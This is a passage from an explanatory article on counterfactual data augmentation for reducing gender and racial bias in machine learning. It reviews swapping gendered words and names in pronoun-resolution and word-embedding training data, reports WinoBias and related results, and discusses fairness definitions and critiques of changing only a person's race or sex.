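# Counterfactual data augmentation for reducing bias in text, images, speech and clinical signals

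## What counterfactual data augmentation is and when an altered copy is valid

Counterfactual data augmentation is a machine learning technique for making a model rely less on a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or religion that should not affect the model's output without good reason. Developers copy each training example, change the attribute in the copy, keep the original correct answer, and train the model on both versions. Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced the technique under this name in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), where they swapped words like "he" and "she" in text. Researchers have since tried it on photographs, voices and medical recordings, where changing the attribute is much harder than swapping a word.

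### How a model comes to depend on a pronoun

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using rules learned from examples rather than written by hand. Each training example has a known answer, called a label, and training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its guesses better match the labels. If a feature tends to accompany the right answer in the training data, these adjustments tend to give it weight, even if the feature has nothing to do with the task.

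A link like this, which holds in the training data but not because of the task itself, is a spurious correlation. It often comes from the data collection method. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with quality in the dataset. A model trained on this data will overrate ordinary horror films.

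Suppose a dataset contains 100 sentences about nurses, of which 90 use "she" and 10 use "he", and 100 sentences about engineers, of which 20 use "she" and 80 use "he". If we blank out the job titles and train a classifier to guess the occupation, it can get 170 of the 200 right using only the pronoun, so training encourages it to rely on the pronoun.

Augmentation removes the incentive. The 90 "she" sentences about nurses each gain a "he" copy, and the 10 "he" sentences each gain a "she" copy, so the nurse sentences now number 100 and 100. The same happens to the engineers. Half of all "she" sentences are now about nurses, and so are half of all "he" sentences, which means that guessing from the pronoun is no better than tossing a coin. In symbols, a dataset D of inputs x with labels y becomes

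D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

where c is whatever procedure changes the attribute. The label y carries over untouched.

The swap has to run in both directions, because adding only "he" copies of "she" sentences would leave 90 "she" and 100 "he" sentences about nurses. It also has to cover the other occupations. If the engineer sentences stayed at 20 "she" and 80 "he", a "she" sentence would still be about a nurse 83% of the time and a "he" sentence only 56% of the time, even with the nurse sentences balanced. The swap balances only what c changes. If the nurse sentences often mention a dress, their copies will too, and "dress" will predict "nurse" as well as before. A feature like this, correlated with the sensitive attribute but left in place by the swap, is a proxy.

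Balancing more than two groups requires more altered copies of each sentence. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, work with five religions, so full balance would take four altered copies of every sentence that mentions one. They note that few existing methods handle more than two groups.

Counterfactual data augmentation can also mean editing an example so that its label changes. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which annotators edited positive film reviews as lightly as they could to make them negative. Such edits are meant to teach the model which words determine the label. When the aim is to make a model ignore sex or race, the label has to stay the same.

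### Adding, replacing and penalising

Adding copies doubles the dataset. A developer who wants to keep it the same size can instead replace each sentence with its swapped version with a probability of one half. Of the 90 "she" sentences about nurses, about 45 become "he", and of the 10 "he" sentences, about 5 become "she", which gives roughly 50 of each. Replacing every sentence would only reverse the stereotype, leaving 10 "she" sentences and 90 "he" sentences.

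Both of these change the data and leave the training procedure alone. The model loses its reason to use the pronoun, but nothing directly forbids it from giving different answers to a sentence and its copy. A third approach does forbid it, or at least charges for it. Training minimises a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and a developer can add a penalty to that number:

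loss on (x, y) + λ · distance between f(x) and f(c(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that researchers in its field use altered pairs in both ways, some to rebalance the data and others to penalise inconsistent predictions. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes a variant that acts on the model's internal representation of the two inputs. During training, it applies a correction that grows when the model treats the inputs differently and fades when it treats them alike.

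### Three conditions for a valid copy

All of these methods depend on the copy being a good one. A counterfactual example is supposed to show how the real example would have been had the sensitive attribute been different, and that takes three things:

1. The attribute changes in all its cues, a cue being any part of the input from which someone could read the attribute.
2. Whatever the attribute does not cause stays fixed.
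3. The correct answer stays the same. This is the assumption of label preservation.

Each can fail in a single sentence. If a program changes only the first pronoun in "The nurse checked his notes before he left," the result is "The nurse checked her notes before he left." The leftover "he" suggests a second person, so a model learning who "he" refers to is trained on a label that fits the original sentence but not the altered one.

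Or the program might produce "The secretary checked her notes before she left." The cues agree, but the occupation has changed along with the pronoun, so the pair no longer isolates the effect of the pronoun. This mistake is plausible. Görge and colleagues complain that published lists of gendered words are often ambiguous, citing one that counts "nurse" as a female word. A program that used such a list would replace "nurse" with another word.

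In the third kind of failure, the altered sentence can read well but have the wrong label. Suppose a program sorts patients' messages by likely cause, and a doctor has labelled "She is 51 and keeps waking with hot flushes" as menopause. Changing "she" to "he" leaves the sentence grammatical but makes the label wrong in nearly every case. A better word list won't fix this, because the patient's sex bears on the answer. The developer has to leave out the altered sentence or ask a doctor to relabel it.

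The second condition is weaker than "change nothing else", because whatever the attribute affects should change with it. If the attribute is sex and the input is a voice, the pitch should change too, because sex affects pitch. Someone therefore has to decide what the attribute causes. The usual tool is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others; a structural causal model adds a function and a noise term for each variable. Data cannot determine which choices are right. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that infinitely many sets of such functions fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not in general identify the right one. They recommend treating the unverifiable parts of a causal model as conjectures.

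One can list most of the cues in a short sentence, but in a recording or a photograph they run throughout the signal, which makes the first two conditions hard to meet together. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, programs that convert one voice into another also disturb rhythm, intonation and speaking rate. Some do not change the attribute at all. One group of researchers converted non-native Dutch speech to new voices, but the accent remained, so they had gained extra speakers with the same accent rather than counterfactuals.

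*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how often altered copies of faces fail. The researchers used an image editor that follows written instructions to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two standard datasets, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators judged each pair on features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline, and on whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. A pair was kept if at least three annotators judged it correct. This left 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs.

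### Fairness to a person and fairness between groups

What would success look like? One answer compares a person with that person's own counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if its output for an individual would have been the same had the individual belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

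Ŷ is the prediction, A is the sensitive attribute and X is everything else on record. Both sides of the equation concern the same person with the same background factors, and only the attribute and its effects differ.

Their example of a violation is an insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A price based on colour alone overcharges them, even though the calculation doesn't use race. Deleting the attribute from the data is therefore not enough, which is a large part of the case for more elaborate methods.

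Group fairness compares groups of real people instead. The version that matters most here is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define for yes-or-no predictions as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

where Y is the true answer. For loans this means that among people who would repay, the same share gets approved in each group, and among people who would default, the same share gets approved by mistake. A simpler requirement, demographic parity, asks for equal approval rates overall. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups default at different rates, while equalized odds always permits one. Equalized odds is also easy to check. It takes a table of predictions, outcomes and groups, and no one has to imagine a counterfactual.

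Neither counterfactual fairness nor equal error rates guarantees the other. For example, a classifier meant to detect blond hair might wrongly label every dark-haired person with long hair as blond. Changing the sex of a face while leaving the hair alone would never change the label, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. But if 80% of dark-haired women and 10% of dark-haired men in the photographs have long hair, it mislabels those same shares of each group. Conversely, a hiring model could favour women for half of all posts and men for the other half by the same margin. Its error rates for women and men might be equal, even though changing an applicant's sex would change the decision in many cases.

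Jung and colleagues found something close to the hair case. They trained classifiers to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW, once with ordinary training, once with edited copies added, and once with a penalty for giving the two images in a pair different predictions. They then measured how often a prediction changed when the sex of the person in the photograph changed, and the largest gap between the sexes under equalized odds.

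| Training | CelebA: predictions that change (%) | CelebA: equalized-odds gap (points) | LFW: predictions that change (%) | LFW: equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Copies added | 4.65 | 44.71 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Pairs penalised | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

The penalty improved counterfactual fairness the most but widened the gap between groups on both datasets. The differences on LFW are small, and the counts of changed predictions come from a few hundred pairs. The team also filtered the copies it used for testing but not those it used for training, and since both came from the same editor with the same instructions, many of the training copies were presumably invalid. The CelebA result is still hard to dismiss, because after the penalty only one prediction in forty depended on the edited features, yet a gap of 51 points remained.

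They attribute this to a proxy, hair length. In these photographs, hair length is correlated with beards and jawlines but not caused by them, so a valid copy leaves it unchanged and a model may still use it. They also prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's equalized-odds gap is at most an average of how far its predictions can move when only the proxy changes. If such a classifier's predictions don't depend on hair length, the gap must be zero.

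This seems to contradict earlier work in which counterfactual fairness did come with group fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that the two can coincide, and that the causal graph determines which kind of group fairness corresponds to counterfactual fairness. For example, if patients enter a dataset partly because of their disease and partly because of their social class, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. If race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them, it is equivalent to demographic parity. But these proofs assume that nothing else influences both the attribute and the rest of the data. That is plausible when the attribute is a table entry recording something fixed at birth, but much less so when it is a set of visible features in a photograph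 of a celebrity. Outside such special cases, counterfactual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) states that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other, even approximately.

### Whether anyone can change only a person's race

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the assumption we have made so far, that one can change a person's race or sex and hold the rest fixed. They think it misunderstands what race and sex are.

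Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that showing officials identical files with different names reduces race to its signs. The objection is not about practical difficulty, since experimenters can change the name on a file even though nobody can change a driver's race during a traffic stop. On the constructivist view, racial categories came from slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law rather than biology, and they shape what a person's other characteristics mean to those who see them. If that is right, no "otherwise identical" person exists for comparison.

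Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misrepresent categories whose supposed causes or effects are part of what defines them. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that one arrow can be altered while the others keep working as before. Their example is being Catholic. It would be wrong to draw Sunday Mass and papal infallibility as either causes or effects of being Catholic, because they are part of what being Catholic is. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, a modular graph would imply that "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects.

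Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works the same way. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The standard causal graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But they think the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what sex is as a social status, so changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same is not as clean a comparison as it appears.

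The problem directly affects the second condition for a valid copy. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, which aims to defend causal models, describe a résumé with the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. The degree could be a cue, which the copy should change, or a fact about the applicant, which it should keep. Anthis and Veitch raise a similar puzzle about Bob, an imaginary Black defendant. They leave open whether the white Bob was born to white parents and whether those parents raised him in the same mostly Black neighbourhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) observes that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which imaginary worlds count.

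Defenders of causal methods have several answers. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each possible by itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) considers experiments that change a signal of race rather than race itself. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers résumés that differed in the name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. One can accept that this reveals discrimination and also believe that race is a social construction. Mossé and colleagues model race as a summary of lower-level features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing race then means changing some of those features, and the modeller has to state which features make up race. On the critics' side, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the common practice of equating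 the effect of perceived race with racial discrimination.

Training a model requires much less, though. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and they leave the analyst to make that judgement for each application. A developer who swaps "he" and "she" needs only to decide that the pronoun should make no difference to the task, and doesn't need a theory of what a woman is.

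This reply seems right, but it means the developer can claim only that the model ignores the cues on a list, not that it would treat people the same if they were of another race. Someone still has to draw up the list, and Weinberger grants that what counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. If a developer changes "Jamal" to "Greg" and leaves "Howard University" alone, the model learns to ignore the name but can still score the applicant lower because of the degree.

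## Swapping gendered words to train a pronoun resolver

English has few words that reveal a person's sex, so a program can swap them using a list. In 2018 two teams independently used such a list to reduce bias in pronoun resolvers. Lu and colleagues named the method counterfactual data augmentation. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) described a similar swap and introduced WinoBias, a test that researchers still use.

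A pronoun resolver performs coreference resolution, which means grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was running late", it has to decide whether "she" refers to the doctor or the nurse. Lu and colleagues worked mainly with the neural network from *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017). This resolver scores each expression against every plausible earlier one, and a higher score means that the two are more likely to refer to the same thing. Not linking the expression has a fixed score of zero, so the resolver chooses the earlier expression with the highest positive score, or no link if all the scores are negative.

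It learns these scores from CoNLL-2012, about 1.3 million words of English with the correct groups marked. The text comes from a larger collection, OntoNotes. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people and characters in OntoNotes who have a gendered pronoun are male, and that mentions of males are more than twice as likely as mentions of females to include a job title. A resolver trained on this text can therefore learn to link "he" to a job.

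### The swap, step by step

Lu and colleagues picked about 120 word pairs by hand, such as "actor" and "actress" or "king" and "queen". Each pair works in both directions. Their simplest procedure, the naive swap, replaces every listed word with its partner. For the resolvers they used a more careful version:

1. Look up each word in the list, and leave it alone if it isn't there.
2. If the word belongs to the same group as a proper name, leave it alone too.
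3. If the word is "her", check its part of speech. A possessive becomes "his" and an object becomes "him".
4. Replace any other listed word with its partner.
5. Copy the correct groups over unchanged and add the new document to the training data.

Swapping the gendered words in "Her teacher was proud of her" should give "His teacher was proud of him", because the first "her" is possessive and the second is an object. A program with only one replacement for "her" would get one of them wrong, producing "him teacher" or "proud of his". Swapping this sentence back is easier, because "his" and "him" both become "her".

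The second step matters in a sentence like "Queen Elizabeth thanked her driver because he had waited." The naive swap gives "King Elizabeth thanked his driver because she had waited." The careful version keeps "Queen" and "her" because they refer to a named person. It changes "he" because the driver has no name, which gives "Queen Elizabeth thanked her driver because she had waited." The driver is still the one who waited, but the pronoun is harder to resolve because "she" could also refer to the queen.

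Leaving pronouns for named people unchanged also keeps the labels correct. If a program turned "Mary told John that he had won" into "Mary told John that she had won", the copied label would wrongly link "she" to John. But pronouns for named people then stay as unbalanced as before. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by replacing names with codes, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". They also collected their word pairs differently, by asking crowd workers to rewrite gendered phrases and extracting the most common changes.

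Even the careful version makes mistakes when its word list contains bad pairs. Lu and colleagues pair "governor" with "matron", so a sentence about a governor vetoing a bill is copied with a matron vetoing it, which changes the person's job as well as their sex. They also pair "sire" with "dam", meaning an animal's father and mother, so "the dam burst" becomes "the sire burst". Checking the part of speech won't prevent this, because "dam" is a noun in both senses.

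Word lists were still in use in 2025, when Görge and colleagues had a language model choose among the listed replacements. This fixes the burst dam example, but not every problem of meaning. In one example from their instructions to the model, the candidates for replacing "young" in "young researcher" include "elderly", "geezer" and "senior", and the recommended choice is "senior". But a senior researcher is one of high rank, not necessarily an old one, so this swap could change the researcher's position rather than their age.

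### Scoring the bias

To measure bias, Lu and colleagues wrote 20 simple sentences, such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", and filled in about 60 occupations. The naive swap then produced a "she" version of each. For an occupation o, the bias is

B(o) = average over the sentences of [s(o, "he") − s(o, "she")]

where s is the resolver's score for linking the occupation to the pronoun. A positive value means that "he" gets the stronger link. The overall score is the average of |B(o)| across occupations. Dropping the signs stops opposite biases from cancelling out. If B is 1.5 for doctors and −2.5 for nurses, the overall score is 2.0, whereas the signed average would be only −0.5.

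The Lee resolver converts scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so adding 3 to a link's score multiplies the odds of that link, relative to no link, by e³, or about 20.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier remedy, word embedding debiasing. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and programs usually learn it from the word's use in large amounts of text. The embedding of "nurse" therefore tends to reflect an association with women. Debiasing finds the component of the embeddings that corresponds to gender and removes it from the embeddings of words that should be neutral. The table shows how each remedy affected the Lee resolver.

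| Treatment | Bias score | Equivalent change in odds | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 20 times | 67.20 |
| Debiased embeddings | 2.03 | 7.6 times | 67.10 |
| Swapped copies | 1.03 | 2.8 times | 67.40 |
| Both | 0.51 | 1.7 times | 67.10 |

F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 and is high only if the resolver finds most of the correct links and makes few false ones. The swap removed about two thirds of the measured bias with a negligible change in F1.

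The swap did about as well on a second resolver, which adjusts its embeddings during training. The bias score fell from 2.95 to 0.93, and F1 barely changed, from 69.10 to 69.02. Debiasing the embeddings before training only reduced the bias to 2.50, because the resolver relearned the associations. Debiasing them after training reduced it to 0.90 but lowered F1 by three points. Combining the swap with debiasing after training overcorrected, leaving a bias of 2.03 in favour of "she".

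Lu and colleagues also reported the signed average bias for this resolver. Before the swap it was 2.74, close to the unsigned average of 2.95, so nearly all of the bias ran in one direction. The resolver linked "he" more strongly to jobs in general, not only to jobs that men mostly do. After the swap the signed average was 0.07 and the unsigned average was 0.93. The general lean towards men had gone, but individual occupations still leaned one way or the other.

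They also trained a small language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Its bias score compares the log probability of a word such as "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a". The untreated model scored 0.054, a difference in probability of only about 5%. The careful swap reduced the score to 0.029 and the naive swap to 0.008. Both left the quality of the predictions almost unchanged, while debiasing the embeddings after training made the predictions much worse.

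Lu and colleagues had expected the naive swap to harm predictions more. They suggest that its slightly better predictions were due to chance, since only about 7,600 of the 36,700 training sentences contained a gendered word. Its advantage on bias is easier to explain, because the bias score also uses the naive swap. Training with that swap gives the model the same kind of pair used in the test.

They also tracked bias during training. Without augmentation, bias grew as the models' errors shrank, as one would expect if gender helped the models fit the data. Augmentation prevented most of that growth.

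### Counting mistakes with WinoBias

A pronoun resolver can score "he" and "she" differently and still give the right answer for both. In "The doctor ran because she was late", the doctor is the only candidate, so a resolver that scores the link between "doctor" and the pronoun at 8 for "he" and 5 for "she" resolves both versions correctly. WinoBias counts mistakes on sentences with two candidates, where a difference in scores can change the answer.

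Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations from US labour statistics, ranging from carpenters (2% women) to secretaries (95% women). They built 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations. Some require knowledge of the world, as in "The manager hired the secretary because she needed help", where "she" is the manager. Others can be solved by grammar, as in "The sheriff stopped the librarian and then questioned him", where "him" has to be the librarian. Each sentence has a version with the other pronoun, so the correct answer fits the stereotype in one version and goes against it in the other. A resolver passes if it does equally well on both.

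The Lee resolver failed badly. Zhao and colleagues then retrained it with coded names, swapped copies and debiased embeddings all together.

| Sentences | Treatment | F1, fits stereotype | F1, against stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | None | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| World knowledge | All three | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Grammar | None | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Grammar | All three | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

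The gaps almost vanished, but the resolver didn't get better at the task. On the knowledge sentences, its score fell where the stereotype had helped by about as much as it rose where the stereotype had hurt, so its average stayed at 61.3. On the grammar sentences, the gap narrowed almost entirely because the resolver did worse on the stereotypical versions. The treatment stopped the resolver from using stereotypes as a shortcut but left it with little else to rely on. On ordinary OntoNotes documents, F1 fell slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5.

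In preliminary tests on a separate half of WinoBias, with names already coded, adding swapped copies reduced the gap from 21.3 to 5.9 points on the knowledge sentences and from 16.1 to 2.8 on the grammar sentences. Debiasing the embeddings instead reduced the gaps to 7.9 and 0.9. The two remedies were about equally good on WinoBias, but on Lu and colleagues' score the swap removed twice as much bias from the same resolver, so how good a remedy looks depends a lot on the measure.

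Zhao and colleagues also tested two older designs. One learns weights for features specified by its designers, and its gaps fell from 4.6 and 10.7 points to 1.7 and 0.6 after treatment. The other runs entirely on handwritten rules and was the most biased of the three resolvers, with gaps of 34.5 and 21.2 points. Augmentation can't reduce that bias because a rule-based resolver doesn't learn from training data.

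These sentences are deliberately difficult. Gender matters less in ordinary text, where other cues usually show who a pronoun refers to. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in OntoNotes documents, the F1 of the Lee resolver, trained with coded names, fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

A third team, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), published a similar test at the same time under the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Their test paired each occupation with a bystander, such as a passenger. Replacing "he" with "she" changed the answer in 68% of pairs for a rule-based resolver, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one. The programs also exaggerated real imbalances. Women were 38.5% of US managers and about 5% of the managers mentioned in a large collection of web news, but none of the three resolvers ever linked a female pronoun to "manager". Both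 teams warn that tests like theirs can reveal bias but can't prove its absence.

All these resolvers are now outdated. *Review of coreference resolution in English and Persian* (2022) lists a 2019 system that reached an F1 of 76.6 on the same benchmark. WinoBias is still in use, and gaps persist in some newer language models. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, tested five models on its sentences, all with downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters. The gap in accuracy ranged from 6.7 points for the largest Qwen model to 29.2 for a small Llama model, which got 89.0% of the stereotypical sentences right and 59.8% of the others. When the researchers added mistakes typical of people learning English to about 30% of the words, the gaps grew to between 12.2 and 34.4 points. These gaps are differences in accuracy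 on a two-way choice, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 gaps of 2018. Modern models may also have seen the test sentences in training, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, points out. If so, a small gap could partly reflect memorization.

### Why rules were enough

The swap was easy because the gender cues in text are separate words. A program can change "she" to "he" without changing the rest of the sentence. Since one word replaces another, the labels, which record the positions of expressions, still match the text.

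The main cues are also few enough to list. Pronouns, titles and family words account for much of what openly marks a person's sex in English, though names and languages with grammatical gender make swapping harder.

Finally, the correct answer usually doesn't depend on gender. If a sentence says the manager needed help, the pronoun refers to the manager whether it is "he" or "she". Rudinger and colleagues checked this for their own test by showing each of its 720 sentences to ten crowd workers. The majority chose the intended answer in 718, and the two exceptions both used "they". The assumption fails when a name indicates someone's sex, as with Mary and John, so both swaps need a special rule for names.

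Lu and colleagues' program uses the parts of speech and correct coreference groups that come with CoNLL-2012. A developer who wanted to exempt named people in the same way on unlabelled text would first have to work out which pronouns refer to them, which is the task the resolver is supposed to learn. Zhao and colleagues' version is easier to reuse because it needs only a program that finds names and another that labels parts of speech.

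### Cues outside the list

One weakness of the bias score is that Lu and colleagues used the same kind of swap to make both the training data and the test, and they remark that one would expect naive augmentation to eliminate the measured bias completely. The resolver test is even narrower than the list, since all 20 of its sentences use "he" and the only swap it tests is "he" for "she". A low score shows that the resolver treats the two pronouns alike next to a job title, but the resolver could still associate "nurse" with other words that people mostly use about women.

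In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, Dawkins (2021) looked for such associations using sentences with no gendered words, such as "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful." "They" is meant to refer to the doctor, but a resolver that associates both nursing and beauty with women is likely to choose the nurse. Dawkins compared accuracy on 4,096 sentences like this with accuracy on 4,096 in which the stereotype favors the correct answer. The resolver tested was a successor to the one Lu and colleagues used.

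| Treatment | WinoBias gap | Gap without gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Swapped copies | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Debiased embeddings | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| Both | 2.1 | 27.0 |

Swapping alone reduced both gaps, so its effect reached beyond the words on the list. Presumably the resolver had learned part of the association between nurses and women from pronouns, and balancing the pronouns weakened it. A developer who relied on WinoBias would instead have chosen the combination that nearly passed it, but that combination was the worst of the four on sentences without gendered words, and worse than no treatment.

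The two remedies don't always clash. With embeddings debiased by a different method, adding swapped copies reduced the gap without gendered words from 18.3 to 2.4 points. But on WinoBias the same resolver overcorrected, scoring 7 points higher on sentences that went against the stereotype than on those that matched it.

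## Names and grammatical gender

Lu and colleagues' careful swap skips words that refer to named people. This leaves a lot of text unchanged, since news stories and encyclopedias are often about named people. They also worked only in English, which has little grammatical gender. In 2019, one team extended the rules to names, and another extended them to languages such as Spanish and Hebrew.

### Finding a partner for every name

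*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) points out that skipping named people can backfire. Its example is a passage that introduces Tom and continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". The program copies this passage unchanged, so the training data contains it twice. Suppose 80 passages about named executives use "he" and 20 use "she". After augmentation there are 160 and 40. The ratio stays the same, but "he" now leads by 120 passages instead of 60, so the balanced sentences about unnamed executives have to make up for a larger surplus.

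Hall Maudslay and colleagues' first remedy is counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words in a document with probability one half instead of adding a swapped copy. The program chooses once per document, because choosing for each sentence could change the same person from "he" to "she" partway through a story. The team also objects to duplication because it produces strange text, in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times, almost none occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is too small for the length. They acknowledge that the effect of this on a model is hard to predict.

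Substitution stops the passage about Tom from being doubled, but "he" still refers to an executive. The second remedy is to swap the name too, which means that "Tom" needs a partner. The team used the US Social Security Administration's records of first names, which cover births since 1879 and show how many boys and girls received each name. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each sex and looked for partners that were similar in two respects:

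- **Frequency.** If "James" became "Sybil", a rare name would suddenly appear in thousands of contexts typical of men. A model could then treat "Sybil" as a male name.
- **Gender-specificity.** If "Taylor", which both sexes use, were paired with "John", every male Taylor would become John. The name would still be a man's, but the pronouns around it would change to "she" and "her".

Each name becomes a point on a graph, with its count for the sex that uses it more on one axis and its count for the other sex on the other. The task is to find the one-to-one pairing π of male names m with female names that minimises

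Σ distance(m, π(m))

Pairing names this way is a bipartite matching problem, and the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying every possible one. A separate program recognises names in running text and distinguishes "Rose" and "Mark" from the flower and the verb.

Swapping names also lets the program run on unlabelled text, because it doesn't have to identify who each pronoun refers to. If the list pairs Mary with James and John with Linda, "Mary told John that he had won" becomes "James told Linda that she had won", and "she" refers to Linda just as "he" referred to John.

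### Direct and indirect bias in word embeddings

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the swap on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. These can be biased in two ways. Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and an explicitly gendered one, such as "programmer" and "he". Indirect bias is an association between two seemingly neutral words that people tend to use about the same sex, such as "nurse" and "receptionist".

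Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing direct bias can leave indirect bias nearly untouched. They examined two methods that adjust the embeddings themselves and measure a word's bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest bias before treatment and grouped them into two clusters by similarity, without using gender labels. Even after debiasing, the clusters matched the direction of the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases with one method and 85.6% with the other. Moving words along one line changes their distance from "he" and "she", but words that were close to each other mostly stay close.

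For direct bias, Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the Word Embedding Association Test. It first computes how much closer a word w is to a set of male words M than to a set of female words F:

s(w) = average similarity of w to M − average similarity of w to F

The test then compares two groups of words, such as mathematics and the arts. The score d is the difference between the groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s. A score of zero means no association, and a positive score means the embeddings reflect the stereotype. The team trained embeddings on Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and on Wikipedia.

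| Treatment | Gigaword: maths v arts | Gigaword: science v arts | Gigaword: careers v family | Wikipedia: maths v arts | Wikipedia: science v arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Naive swap, copies added | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Substitution, named people skipped | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Substitution, names swapped | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
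| Debiased embeddings | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Debiased embeddings, names included | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

Swapping names left no statistically detectable bias in the first two tests on Gigaword, but on Wikipedia the bias shrank and remained significant. The name swap helped least on the careers test, even though that test uses first names as its gendered words. Every form of swapping left a highly significant bias in that test on Wikipedia. Adjusting the embeddings directly, with the names included, did better on most of these tests.

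The ranking reverses for indirect bias. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the clustering experiment, substitution with names reduced the match between clusters and gender by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. Adjusting the embeddings reduced it by only 11% and 1%, even with the same 5,000 names, so the longer word list can't fully explain the difference. Substitution probably does better because swapping changes the contexts from which the program learns every embedding, including those of words not on the list.

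Much of the gender information remained, however. The team trained a classifier on 1,000 of the most biased words and used it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. On Wikipedia, it was right 88.9% of the time after the name swap, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of what it recovered may be harmless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "engineer" and "car" may both lean male but would probably be related anyway.

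The swap also preserved legitimate information about gender. The untreated embeddings had a 9.3% error rate on Gigaword for analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to ...", and swapping lowered it. The best version of the direct adjustment had a 27.1% error rate.

### Changing a whole Spanish sentence

Swapping gendered words from a list readily produces errors in Spanish, because articles and adjectives must agree with the noun. In "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"), replacing "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" leaves a feminine noun with a masculine article and two masculine adjectives. The correct version, "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", changes four words. Hebrew marks gender on verbs as well.

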